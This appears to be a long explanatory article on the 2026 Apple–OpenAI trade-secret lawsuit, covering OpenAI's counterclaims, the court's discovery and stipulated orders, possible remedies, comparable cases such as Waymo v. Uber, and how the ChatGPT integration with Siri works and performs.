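OpenAI says Apple demands that suppliers identify their OpenAI projects and the people who work on them. These demands cover the identities, locations and responsibilities of workers with previous Apple experience, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. Constantin reports that Apple then allegedly tries to keep anyone who has worked on OpenAI's products off Apple jobs.

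OpenAI gives several examples but does not name the suppliers:

- One moved its OpenAI work to a night shift, which raised OpenAI's costs. Free Press Journal describes it as a specialist finishing company.
- Another dropped planned work "because of threats from Apple".
- Others moved or rescheduled meetings with OpenAI so that Apple would not see them, and said they feared losing Apple's business.

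OpenAI also accuses Apple of "coercing and threatening" suppliers and of pressing at least one to stop working with it altogether, according to Faisal.

Apple denies trying to suppress competition in making AI devices. In the published accounts, its denial is general and does not address the night shift or the dropped work. Apple could admit some of the facts and still argue that it was only enforcing its contracts.

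Apple says in its complaint that its metal-finishing partner must reserve certain facilities for Apple and keep the confidential work exclusive. Neither side has said publicly whether this partner is the finishing company that moved OpenAI's work to the night. If it is, the night shift may simply be how it keeps the two customers' work apart. Constantin writes that the finishing company made the change so that OpenAI's work would not overlap with Apple's.

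Apple could defend its questions about staff in a similar way. A technician who knows Apple's process might use it on OpenAI's parts, even by accident, and Apple can hardly check for this without knowing who works on what. This defense is weaker if Apple wanted to keep people off its projects merely because they had once worked on OpenAI's, since that looks more like a penalty for working with OpenAI than a way to protect secrets.

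California law makes it easier for OpenAI to sue over some of these examples than over others. To win a claim of interference with an existing contract, OpenAI must show that:

- it had a valid contract with the supplier
- Apple knew about the contract
- Apple intentionally acted to cause a breach or disruption
- a breach or disruption followed and caused OpenAI a loss

Making the contract more expensive to carry out can be enough, even if the supplier doesn't break it, so the night shift might qualify if Apple caused it.

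OpenAI's claim over the dropped work may be harder to prove. If the supplier had only planned to do the work, there may have been no contract yet, and OpenAI would also have to show that Apple did something wrongful in itself, such as breaking a law. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court applied the same requirement to contracts that either side can end at any time.

So the content of the "threats" would matter a great deal. Companies are generally free to choose their suppliers, and a supplier's fear of losing Apple's orders does not by itself show that Apple broke the law. Apple might have broken the law if it falsely claimed that OpenAI's work was illegal or demanded that a supplier break a binding contract.

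The court also held in *Ixchel* that contracts limiting whom a business may deal with, such as exclusivity agreements, are valid only if they are reasonable, which courts judge by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement that reserves one machine for Apple's secret process would probably pass this test more easily than one that stops a factory from making anything for OpenAI.

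OpenAI also argues more broadly that Apple cannot lawfully use its power over suppliers and engineers to shut out rival buyers and employers, according to *OpenAI стверджує, що Apple тиснула на постачальників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's report. This sounds like an antitrust argument, although Faisal mentions no federal antitrust claim. OpenAI might be able to make it under California's Unfair Competition Law, but it would have to show harm to competition as well as to its own business. Apple would probably answer that OpenAI has still engaged several of Apple's suppliers, including Foxconn.

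OpenAI's best argument about suppliers may concern the information Apple allegedly demanded from them. A company that builds unreleased devices for OpenAI has very likely promised to keep them secret. If Apple pressed it for confidential details, Apple may have induced it to break that promise. The DTSA lists this among its "improper means", and Apple accuses OpenAI of much the same thing. However, a list of employees might not be a trade secret, so OpenAI would need to show exactly what Apple asked for and what the suppliers told it.

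### Personal accounts and the alleged trap

OpenAI's third accusation is that Apple encourages employees to work on their personal Apple devices and accounts, then prevents an orderly separation of work and private files when they leave. OpenAI says this puts Apple in "a situation in which it can accuse virtually any departing employee" of theft. It calls this a "trap" and compares leaving Apple to the Eagles song "Hotel California", in which guests can check out but never leave.

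OpenAI also says Apple keeps access to former employees' devices and accounts, which lets it "monitor and ensnare" people who join competitors. Pritchard reports that OpenAI specifically accuses Apple of reading a former engineer's iMessages. OpenAI, Liu and Tan have said that Apple's lawsuit relied on unauthorized monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple.

Apple says it found former employees' messages on laptops it had issued. Both accounts could be partly true, because a work laptop still signed in to someone's personal account can keep receiving that person's messages. The legal question would then be whether Apple had permission to read them. Its policies for work devices might give it that permission, especially if they rule out any expectation of privacy there. Apple would find it much harder to justify using the laptop to open material stored only in a private account.

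Apple replies that the case concerns employees "deliberately stealing, accessing, and using" its secrets, and is "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". This suggests that Apple does not intend to pursue people merely because old work files remained in their iCloud accounts. It also draws attention back to Liu's alleged downloads from network storage, which the iCloud explanation does not cover.

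The accusation is therefore partly a defense and partly a set of possible claims. In its defense, OpenAI can argue that Apple failed to protect its secrets, or that people who kept files did not knowingly take them. These arguments could at most help OpenAI defeat Apple's claims, and would not entitle it to any money.

Apple's alleged reading of Liu's messages could support a separate claim, because federal and California laws restrict access to private accounts and communications. But Liu would be the more natural person to sue, because the messages were his. OpenAI would have to show that Apple's conduct harmed it too. It might instead ask the judge to exclude the messages, although civil courts do not have to exclude evidence just because a party obtained it improperly.

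OpenAI's challenge to Apple's employment contracts looks more like a claim in its own right. OpenAI says the contracts treat almost everything employees learn as secret and bar them from recruiting Apple colleagues for a year after they leave. California courts have struck down similar restrictions. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), for example, a state appeals court refused to enforce a clause that barred former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. An older decision allowed such a clause, so the law is not completely settled, but it has moved in OpenAI's favor.

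OpenAI may find it difficult to show that these contracts have harmed its ability to hire engineers. It says Apple wants to intimidate employees who are thinking of leaving, but it also says 400 people have already left Apple to join OpenAI. Still, others may have stayed because they were afraid of a lawsuit, and OpenAI may still be able to get an injunction against the recruiting clause.

### ChatGPT and the next steps in court

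None of the reported counterclaims concerns ChatGPT's integration into Apple's software, which news reports about the filing mention only as background. In May, OpenAI was considering a notice of breach of contract over the integration, but the contract claims reported in November concern Apple's alleged interference with OpenAI's suppliers.

OpenAI could probably still sue over the integration later in a separate case. Under the federal rules, a defendant must normally bring any counterclaim that arises from the same events as the plaintiff's claims, or lose it. But a dispute about how Siri presents ChatGPT has little to do with claims about stolen hardware files.

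Apple commented to the press on November 27, but it must also respond in court. The federal rules normally allow 21 days, which would give Apple until December 18 unless the judge sets another date or the parties agree on one. Apple could answer each allegation or ask the judge to dismiss some of the counterclaims. A motion to dismiss might well focus on the suppliers, because OpenAI names none of them in its public account.

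Apple also claimed in its statement that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". Gulf News instead reports that OpenAI pledged in October not to use the information, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to issue an order against it. In either case, the restriction concerns Apple's information and does not show whether Apple has used any of OpenAI's.

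## What has the court ordered, and what could it still order?

Since October 16, 2026, OpenAI and the other defendants have been under a court order not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information. They agreed to the order, and the judge made no finding that any of them had misused a trade secret. He has also told OpenAI to hand over some evidence early. He has not stopped OpenAI from developing a device or from employing anyone.

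If Apple wins, the court could make the restrictions permanent and award damages. The total could reach three times Apple's proven loss and OpenAI's gain if the theft was deliberate and malicious.

### Apple's request for an injunction

The case began before a magistrate judge, who can decide a civil case only if every party consents. Apple appears to have declined, according to 9to5Mac. The court then reassigned the case to District Judge Edward Davila in San Jose and assigned disputes over evidence to Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

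In July, Apple tried to negotiate restrictions with OpenAI. Apple says OpenAI agreed not to use Apple's information and to preserve evidence, but did not agree to forensic inspections or a search of its systems, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. On August 3, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI and the two former Apple employees, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The injunction would enforce the terms OpenAI had accepted, allow the inspections and require OpenAI to return any Apple information it still had. OpenAI called the request unnecessary.

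A company that wants a preliminary injunction must normally show four things, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008):

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not repair later
- the order would do more good to it than damage to the other side
- the order is in the public interest

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Davila, also accepts a weaker case on the first point if the company raises serious questions and would suffer far more without the order than its opponent would with it.

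On irreparable harm, Apple argued that each day without an injunction let OpenAI build more of Apple's knowledge into its hardware, making the harm "increasingly more difficult to unwind". This is a sensible worry about trade secrets in general, because deleting a file does not remove the secret from a design it has already shaped. But the argument assumes OpenAI was using the information, which OpenAI denied and Apple had not directly shown.

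The third point favored Apple more clearly. OpenAI said it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets, so an order not to use them should have burdened it very little. Inspections were a greater burden because they could expose OpenAI's unreleased products to a competitor.

### The dispute over evidence

On August 4, Apple also asked for expedited discovery, which would make OpenAI produce documents and witnesses earlier than usual. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple renews push for expedited discovery in OpenAI trade secret misappropriation lawsuit*, Apple wanted written answers within 30 days and a deposition from OpenAI (questioning of a witness under oath by lawyers before trial) within 50 days.

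OpenAI and the other defendants objected that the ordinary exchange of evidence would soon cover the same material. They also said Apple's requests had little to do with the injunction and seemed aimed at getting "an improper peek" at OpenAI's product plans. Apple replied that it might otherwise wait "months or years" to question witnesses while OpenAI prepared a device for sale. It agreed to limit its document requests to material from August 1, 2023 onward, about six months before Tang Tan left Apple.

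Apple also argued that evidence might disappear. Bot Mutiny reports that the two sides' forensic experts disagreed over devices belonging to Chang Liu, the engineer accused of downloading Apple's files. Apple's expert concluded that in March 2026 Liu used a file containing an Apple trade secret. Apple said that in June, Liu told Alyssa Peng, who is not a defendant, to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to start using them more.

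Restoring a device normally erases it, and using it afterwards can overwrite any remaining traces. If Liu gave that advice, he may have wanted to hide something, or he may just have wanted clean, working devices. The quoted words are consistent with either.

The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used an alleged trade-secret file with any AI platform. The defendants also pointed out that Apple did not claim Liu or Peng had deleted or restored anything.

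The experts' findings do not necessarily conflict, because Liu could have opened an Apple file, or even relied on it in his work, without putting it into an AI tool. The defense expert's finding, as reported, therefore covers a narrower question than the one that matters most to Apple's case.

Davila declined to decide which expert was right, but he found Apple's concern about losing logs and metadata (records of when someone opened, copied or changed a file) "well-taken". He needed only good cause to order early discovery, and a risk of losing evidence can be good cause.

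The question could come up again at trial. Under the federal rules, a judge who finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the party that destroyed it. Carelessness alone is not enough for that penalty.

### The October 13 order

Davila ruled on expedited discovery on October 13 without hearing oral argument. He granted Apple's more specific requests and held back the ones that would have opened most of OpenAI's hardware research.

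| Apple's request | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Forensic images (exact copies of devices or accounts) that the defendants had already collected | Granted |
| Guides, scripts, checklists and similar documents for interviewing Apple candidates for OpenAI's hardware group, including its robotics team | Granted |
| All conversations between Liu and Peng on the messaging app LINE since January 1, 2026 | Granted |
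| Depositions of Liu, Tan and Peng | Granted |
| Deposition of a fourth person | Refused for now |
| Deposition of OpenAI and io as companies | Granted, including on the roles of Tan, Liu, Peng and one unnamed person |
| All research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware | Refused at this stage |
| Requests that use the term "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred |

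The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five days for material they had already collected. Apple could take the three individual depositions within 30 days of receiving all the responses.

Apple can renew its refused requests on research later, because Davila said such requests belonged in ordinary discovery. He deferred the requests about "Apple Originated Information" because the term was "amorphous as currently defined", and gave Apple five days to discuss a narrower definition with the defendants and submit it. OpenAI had made a similar complaint since July, saying that nobody could search for Apple's secrets until Apple identified them.

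OpenAI won some other points. Davila said the requests were still "quite broad" after Apple narrowed them, and that complying would be "onerous". He called the defendants' fear that Apple wanted to "rummage through" a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous". But he said they had ignored the preliminary identification of trade secrets that Apple had already given them. So by October, OpenAI had more detail about the trade secrets than the five wide categories in the public complaint.

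Apple should learn more from the order about how information reached OpenAI than about what OpenAI did with it. Interview guides could show whether asking for "actual parts" was company policy or a few people's habit. The LINE messages could fill gaps in Apple's account of Liu. But Apple did not get the research files on finishes and batteries, which would be the more natural place to look for an Apple secret inside an OpenAI design.

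### What did the judge say on October 14?

Davila said at a hearing on October 14 that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to a Bloomberg report republished as Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). This was a spoken remark, and he never had to issue a written ruling.

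He was less sympathetic to Apple's other main request, to inspect every device and storage system that contained its secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit the inspections to a small number of employees. Desmarais said OpenAI did not have 400 bad apples, only "a few", and knew who they were.

The remark is encouraging for Apple, because a judge should grant an injunction only if he or she thinks the company asking for it has at least a serious case. But it does not predict the verdict, because a jury would hear much more evidence and is not bound by a judge's early view of the merits. Davila may also have found the decision easy because OpenAI said it had no use for the information it would be barred from using.

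At the same hearing, OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed information while the case is pending (the October undertaking), according to Mendes (2026), *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*.

### Is the October undertaking binding?

The undertaking became a court order two days later. Apple and all the defendants signed a joint stipulation, a formal agreement that they filed with the court, on October 15. Davila granted it on October 16, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), which summarizes the order. Under its terms, the defendants must:

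- not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential or trade-secret information
- not destroy relevant evidence
- submit forensic images of employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information, for Apple's expert to inspect within 14 days

The order also declared Apple's motion for a preliminary injunction moot, meaning that Davila no longer needed to decide it.

Apple was right to say in November that a court had ordered OpenAI not to use Apple's information. Reports that OpenAI had pledged not to use it were also right, because the pledge came before the order. But Apple's wording was a little misleading, because saying the court had ordered OpenAI to "stop using" the information implies that OpenAI had been using it. The Dispute Index notes that the agreement does not settle whether anyone took a trade secret.

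The order's legal force matters more than who proposed it, because if OpenAI breaks the order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines or stricter terms. If OpenAI had only made a promise in a letter and then broken it, Apple would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

Apple now has a court order covering what OpenAI had already accepted in July, and a narrower inspection than it wanted. The inspection covers 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. OpenAI has 400 former Apple employees, but 14 is close to the number of people Apple had accused by August, when Law360 reported that Apple suspected at least 11 people beyond those in its complaint. The Dispute Index's summary of the terms does not include a search of OpenAI's systems.

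The order could still be difficult to enforce. Federal rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. "Apple confidential or trade secret information" is a very broad phrase, and Davila had objected to a similar one only three days earlier. Unless the stipulation defines that phrase more closely, OpenAI, if accused of contempt, could argue that it did not know a particular fact was covered.

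Forensic images can show that someone kept a file, opened it or copied it to another device, but not that an engineer remembered a test result from Apple and used it in a meeting. The order also forbids using a remembered result if it is confidential, but Apple would probably need a witness or a document to prove that this happened.

The restrictions apply only to the defendants. No reported order bars Apple from using OpenAI's information, although OpenAI could ask for one now that it has filed counterclaims.

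### What has happened since, and what comes next?

OpenAI's 14 days to answer the discovery order ended on October 27. By October 28, Davila's court had granted more of Apple's requests, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). OpenAI had to provide further details about its employees' use of devices and tools, and about its recruitment practices. These may be narrower versions of some requests Davila had deferred two weeks earlier.

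The deadline for inspecting the forensic images was October 30. If Apple had received everything by then, the depositions of Liu, Tan and Peng would have been due by the end of November. The later discovery order may have postponed the depositions.

Davila has decided very little apart from discovery and the agreed order. OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss on November 27, before Davila had ruled on it. Apple had opposed the motion in August, arguing that under Ninth Circuit precedent a case should continue when both sides offer a plausible explanation of the same facts, MacRumors reported.

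Apple's answer to the counterclaims is due on December 18 unless the judge or the parties have changed the date. The court must also hold a case management conference, where the judge and lawyers plan the rest of the case. The court canceled the one set for October 13 when the case changed judges. Reports of the October rulings don't mention a new conference date or a trial date, which judges often set at or after that conference. A trial in a case of this size could easily be more than a year away.

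### What could the court order after a trial?

Apple asks for a permanent injunction barring the defendants from possessing, using or disclosing its secrets, the return of all its property, and a declaration that the defendants have no right to use its information. It also wants damages, interest and its lawyers' fees. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the injunctions Apple seeks as "broad".

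A ban on using a trade secret could affect a product that contains the secret or that OpenAI cannot make without it, although Apple does not explicitly ask the court to ban an OpenAI device.

To get a permanent injunction, Apple would have to win a verdict and show again that it faces irreparable harm and that money would not be enough. Under the DTSA, if exceptional circumstances would make an injunction unfair, a court may let the defendant keep using the secret and pay a royalty. The payments can last only as long as the court could have banned the use.

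The DTSA's protection for employees would also limit any order. The court could not make OpenAI dismiss Tan for what he knows, but if Apple proved that he was likely to misuse a particular secret, the judge could bar him from working with one supplier or on one component.

Under the DTSA, a court can award damages for both the owner's actual loss and the defendant's gain from the theft (unjust enrichment), but it must not count the same money twice. Instead of either, it can set a reasonable royalty, roughly what the two companies might have agreed on for use of the secret.

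If the theft was "willful and malicious", the court can punish the defendant by adding exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary damages. Apple alleges that OpenAI and io acted willfully and maliciously. It uses only "willful" in its claim against Tan, but uses both words when it asks for exemplary damages at the end of the complaint.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a phone maker proves a rival stole its recipe for gluing glass to metal. The phone maker lost $20 million in profit on sales the rival took. The rival made $10 million in profit on those sales and saved $30 million on experiments.

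| Item (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Phone maker's lost profit | $20 million |
| Rival's savings on experiments | $30 million |
| Rival's profit on the same sales | Not added, because the lost profit already covers these sales |
| Ordinary damages | $50 million |
| Largest possible exemplary damages | $100 million |
| Largest possible total | $150 million |

If the plaintiff could not adequately prove either the loss or the savings, the court might use a royalty instead. A 2% royalty on $400 million of the rival's sales would be $8 million. Exemplary damages could add as much as $16 million, for a total of $24 million. The size of the award can therefore depend heavily on how the court calculates it.

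Apple may have trouble proving lost sales, because OpenAI has not yet sold a device. It is more likely to rely on unjust enrichment, and it already alleges that OpenAI avoided "the substantial investment Apple has made". Courts disagree about when a company can recover such savings. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the federal appeals court in New York threw out an award of about $285 million for avoided development costs, partly because the secrets had kept their value to their owner and an injunction already prevented further use. That decision does not bind a California court, and other appeals courts have been more willing to allow such awards, but OpenAI would very likely cite it.

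Apple may also have to pursue Liu for money in arbitration, because the exception to arbitration in his employment contract covers only preliminary injunctions. The October order replaced Apple's motion for a preliminary injunction, so Liu could now argue that the rest of the dispute with him does not belong in court.

OpenAI can seek the same remedies for its own DTSA claim against Apple. The Act also lets a court make a company that sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees. OpenAI would struggle to show that Apple sued in bad faith after the judge said he was likely to grant an injunction.

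### What happened in *Waymo v. Uber* and *Apple v. Rivos*?

JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) mentions two earlier lawsuits in the same federal district, both of which ended in settlements. These cases give some idea of what can happen to a product and to the people accused.

Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that Anthony Levandowski, a Waymo engineer, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to start a company that Uber soon bought. As in Apple's case, the evidence of the downloads was much stronger than the evidence that the new employer had used the files.

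In May 2017, Judge William Alsup granted a limited preliminary injunction. He ordered Uber to get the files back and to keep Levandowski away from its work on lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings. He did not stop Uber's self-driving program. Uber fired Levandowski later that month, after he refused to cooperate with its investigation.

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, during the first week of trial. Waymo received a stake in Uber worth about $245 million, and Uber agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles. In November 2019, Uber told investors that an independent expert had made adverse findings about some functions in its self-driving software, and that the company might still have to pay for a license or change the design.

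The consequences were worse for Levandowski than for the product. An arbitration panel ordered him to pay Google about $179 million for breaking his employment agreements. He also pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he served any of it. Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI is civil, and nobody has reported related criminal charges.

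*Apple v. Rivos* is closer to the present dispute in some ways. In April 2022, Apple sued Rivos, a chip startup that had hired more than 40 Apple employees, alleging that some of them had taken gigabytes of files about Apple's chip designs. In August 2023, the court dismissed the trade-secret claims against Rivos itself but allowed Apple to rewrite them and to pursue contract claims against former employees. Rivos then filed counterclaims attacking Apple's employment contracts, much as OpenAI has now done.

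In February 2024 Apple and Rivos told the court they had reached an agreement that could settle their case. It allowed a forensic examination of Rivos's systems so that Apple could recover any confidential information there. Rivos kept developing its chips and raised more than $250 million two months later. There was no public finding that the chips contained Apple's secrets, and no court ordered Rivos to stop making them.

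Neither case shows what a court would do after a full trial, because both settled first. But the Rivos settlement suggests why the forensic images matter so much. If they show that a few people kept Apple files and nobody else received them, the companies could agree to remove the files and check the affected work, as Apple and Rivos did. If the images show that the files reached OpenAI's hardware teams, Apple could demand much more. The Uber case suggests that checking a product for another company's secrets can take longer than the lawsuit.

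## How does ChatGPT work on an iPhone, and what does each company gain?

People can use ChatGPT on an iPhone through OpenAI's app or through the ChatGPT integration, which passes requests from Siri and other Apple features to OpenAI. The integration is off until the user turns it on. Apple's new Siri relies on Google's Gemini models and probably needs ChatGPT less than the old one did. Apple reportedly pays OpenAI nothing for the integration. OpenAI hoped to gain new subscribers from it, but told a court in September 2026 that the integration had done far worse than expected.

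### The app and the integration

Users download the ChatGPT app from the App Store like any other app. OpenAI designs it, chooses its models and features, and deals with users directly. The app does not need Siri or Apple Intelligence, and it works on many older iPhones that cannot run Apple Intelligence.

The ChatGPT extension, as Apple calls it, is part of Apple's software, and Apple decides where it appears, when Siri mentions it and what the user must agree to. People can use it without the ChatGPT app or a ChatGPT account. Signing in to the app does not connect the extension, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, so even a paying ChatGPT customer has to set it up separately.

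On iOS 27, the current iPhone operating system, the ChatGPT integration requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a later model, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. The user must be at least 13, or older in some countries, and must live where both ChatGPT and Apple Intelligence are available. To turn it on, the user opens Settings, taps Siri, then ChatGPT, then Set Up, and chooses whether to sign in to a ChatGPT account.

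### What happens to a request?

iOS 27 has two versions of Siri, and they treat ChatGPT differently. Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant, is still in beta, meaning that Apple offers it to the public but is still testing it. It works only on recent iPhones, started with English only, and was not available on iPhones in the European Union at first. Everyone else has the older Siri.

Suppose someone with the older Siri has turned the integration on and asks for a week of vegetarian dinners that use no nuts. In Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, written for iOS 26, Apple describes what happens next:

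1. Siri analyzes the request to decide whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer.
2. If so, Siri asks whether the user wants to use ChatGPT.
3. If the user agrees, Siri sends ChatGPT the request and some information about the device.
4. Siri presents ChatGPT's answer, and the user never has to open the app.

The user can remove the second step by turning off the Confirm Requests setting, which iOS 27 still has for the older Siri. On iOS 26, starting a request with "Ask ChatGPT" also skips the confirmation, although Siri still asks before sending a photo or file.

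In May 2026, Fortune journalist Nusca asked Siri whether OpenAI had ever sued Apple. Siri passed the question to ChatGPT, which correctly answered that OpenAI had not (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri’s ChatGPT integration*).

With Siri AI, a user would have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly and could not turn off confirmation. The new Siri app, which looks like a chatbot, offers another way to choose ChatGPT. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, found that users of a test version could hold down the text field, tap "Ask…" and pick ChatGPT instead of Siri.

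| On iOS 27 | Older Siri | Siri AI (beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Can Siri suggest ChatGPT by itself? | Yes | Apparently not, because the user must ask for it |
| Can the user turn off confirmation? | Yes | No |
| How does the user turn ChatGPT on? | In Siri's ChatGPT settings | In a menu for extensions, with a separate switch for ChatGPT |

The first row probably matters most to OpenAI. The older Siri could send ChatGPT questions from people who had not thought of using it, some of whom might then have become regular users. With Siri AI, requests come only from people who already want ChatGPT, and they could open the app instead.

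The integration also works outside Siri. In Writing Tools, Apple's feature for editing text, users can tap Compose and describe what ChatGPT should write. They can create images with ChatGPT in Apple's Image Playground app. On phones without Siri AI, they can point the camera at an object and ask ChatGPT about it.

### What do OpenAI and Apple learn about the user?

Siri sends ChatGPT the request, any attachments the user has chosen to share, and the phone's time zone, country, device type and language. It also identifies the Apple feature the request came from. Apple hides the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, but gives OpenAI a general location to help prevent fraud and comply with the law.

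What OpenAI may do with a request depends on whether the user has signed in to ChatGPT. If the user hasn't signed in, OpenAI receives nothing tied to their Apple Account. Apple says that in that case OpenAI must use the request only to answer it, must not store it unless the law requires it to, and must not train its models on it. OpenAI makes similar promises in *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*.

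When a user signs in, OpenAI's usual privacy policies apply. OpenAI may keep the user's requests, save them in the chat history and use them to train models, though the user can turn off training in the ChatGPT account settings. Subscribers who sign in also get the paid features of their plan, including OpenAI's more powerful models.

Apple collects some information too, such as the number of requests and their approximate size. If someone starts upgrading a ChatGPT plan through an Apple device, Apple may record which screens the person views and what they click. Apple says it does not connect this to the person's Apple Account.

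These rules limit what OpenAI can gain from people who use ChatGPT without signing in. It has to pay for the computing behind their answers, but it cannot learn who they are or use their requests to improve its models. It benefits mainly if they later open an account, install the app or subscribe.

### Gemini and the choice of assistants

Siri AI resulted from Apple's January 2026 agreement with Google. Apple planned a better Siri for 2024 but delivered it about two years late, and Gemini now supports the rebuilt assistant, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

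On the iPhone, Google's Gemini models help run Siri itself, so someone who asks Siri AI a question may use Gemini without choosing to. ChatGPT is an optional outside service that Siri can pass a question to. Apple said in January that its deal with Google would not affect the ChatGPT integration, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026).

So far Apple has kept its word in that ChatGPT is still available in iOS 27. But the integration was most useful when Siri could not answer difficult questions itself. If Siri AI answers most of them well, fewer people will have a reason to ask for ChatGPT.

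It is less clear whether OpenAI lost the larger role to Google or turned it down. Someone close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that in the fall of 2025 the company made "a conscious decision" not to supply Apple with custom models, because it wanted to focus on its own devices. That may be true, but a company that had lost a contract to a rival might give the same explanation.

Apple has long said it would offer other chatbots alongside ChatGPT. Gurman (2024) reported in *Apple isn’t paying OpenAI to use ChatGPT* that Apple was already discussing adding Gemini in June 2024, and that people familiar with the matter expected an agreement that year. Apple had also held talks with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

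When Apple presented iOS 27 two years later, it still had not announced the rumored support for other chatbots, according to Pritchard's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026). In September, a researcher found hidden code in iOS 27 that would let Claude appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026).

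Hidden code shows that Apple has prepared for a feature, but companies sometimes drop what they have partly built. As of December 2026, ChatGPT is the only outside chatbot that has clearly shipped as a Siri extension. People can still install Claude, Gemini and other chatbots as separate apps.

### Who pays whom?

The integration agreement is not public. Most of what is known about its financial terms comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg in June 2024, shortly after the companies announced the deal. Bloomberg reported that Apple was not paying OpenAI, because Apple believed that exposing ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of users was worth at least as much as a payment. Neither company expected meaningful revenue at first.

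The arrangement favors Apple in the short term because Apple got an advanced chatbot for its phones without paying for it. OpenAI had to pay Microsoft for the computing behind each free answer, so more use would have cost it money unless enough of the new users subscribed.

The same people said Apple eventually hoped to collect a share of what AI companies earn from chatbots on its devices. Apple receives billions of dollars a year from Google for search, and it worried that chatbots would reduce that income. There is no public evidence that Apple and OpenAI have since agreed to share revenue from the integration itself.

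Court filings give firmer evidence that the deal is not exclusive. In August 2025, Elon Musk's X Corp. and xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that the partnership violated antitrust law. Apple told the court that it had no actual exclusivity agreement with OpenAI, according to MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025).

OpenAI asked Apple for two years of exclusivity, and Apple refused, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), which summarizes the Financial Times report. OpenAI's executives also worried that Apple would soon find another AI partner and that OpenAI would then lose its early access to Apple's users.

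Neither the court filings described in the press nor the unnamed sources give a date when the agreement ends.

### What is a subscription worth?

Apple also normally takes a commission when people subscribe to ChatGPT in the iPhone app through Apple's payment system. OpenAI's paid plans started at $20 a month in 2024, and it has since added a cheaper one.

Apple's standard commission on subscriptions has long been 30% in a subscriber's first year and 15% after that. The companies have not said whether OpenAI has negotiated a different rate. At the standard rates, Apple would receive $6 of each $20 payment in the first year and $3 in later years. For a million subscribers who all stay for the full year, the annual amounts would be:

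| How subscribers pay | Total paid | Apple's share | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, first year (30%) | $240 million | $72 million | $168 million |
| In the app, later years (15%) | $240 million | $36 million | $204 million |
| On OpenAI's website | $240 million | $0 | $240 million |

OpenAI would pay card-processing fees out of the last figure but still keep much more than if the same people paid in the app.

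In the United States, an app can also include a link to a payment page outside the App Store. In April 2025, in a case brought by the game company Epic Games, a federal judge ordered Apple to allow such links freely and barred it from charging a commission on the resulting sales. In December 2025, an appeals court upheld most of the order but said Apple should be able to charge some commission, and left the lower court to work out the amount. A sale through a link could therefore fall between the second and third rows of the table, depending on the commission.

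Apple would receive the same $6 commission from a subscriber who downloaded the app after seeing an advertisement and never used ChatGPT through Siri, so the commission is not a payment for the integration. The integration is profitable for OpenAI only if it brings in enough subscribers who would not have signed up anyway.

OpenAI seems to have expected many new subscribers. It had hoped for billions of dollars in extra revenue, according to Wccftech, citing Bloomberg. If OpenAI kept $168 a year from each new subscriber, it would need about six million of them to earn even $1 billion a year.

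### How well has the integration done?

OpenAI gave its most detailed account of the results in an antitrust case filing that became public on September 23, 2026. It said it had expected more subscriptions and a "halo effect" from its association with Apple. But a month after launch, the integration appeared to have started slowly, and OpenAI lowered its forecast of how many weekly users it would add. By the time Musk's companies sued in August 2025, "it was clear that Apple's integration of ChatGPT was dramatically underperforming", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*.

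Press accounts of the filing do not give the original forecast, the lowered forecast or the number of people who used the integration. "Underperforming" therefore means only that the integration did worse than OpenAI had hoped. It could have had several million regular users and still disappointed OpenAI if the company had expected tens of millions.

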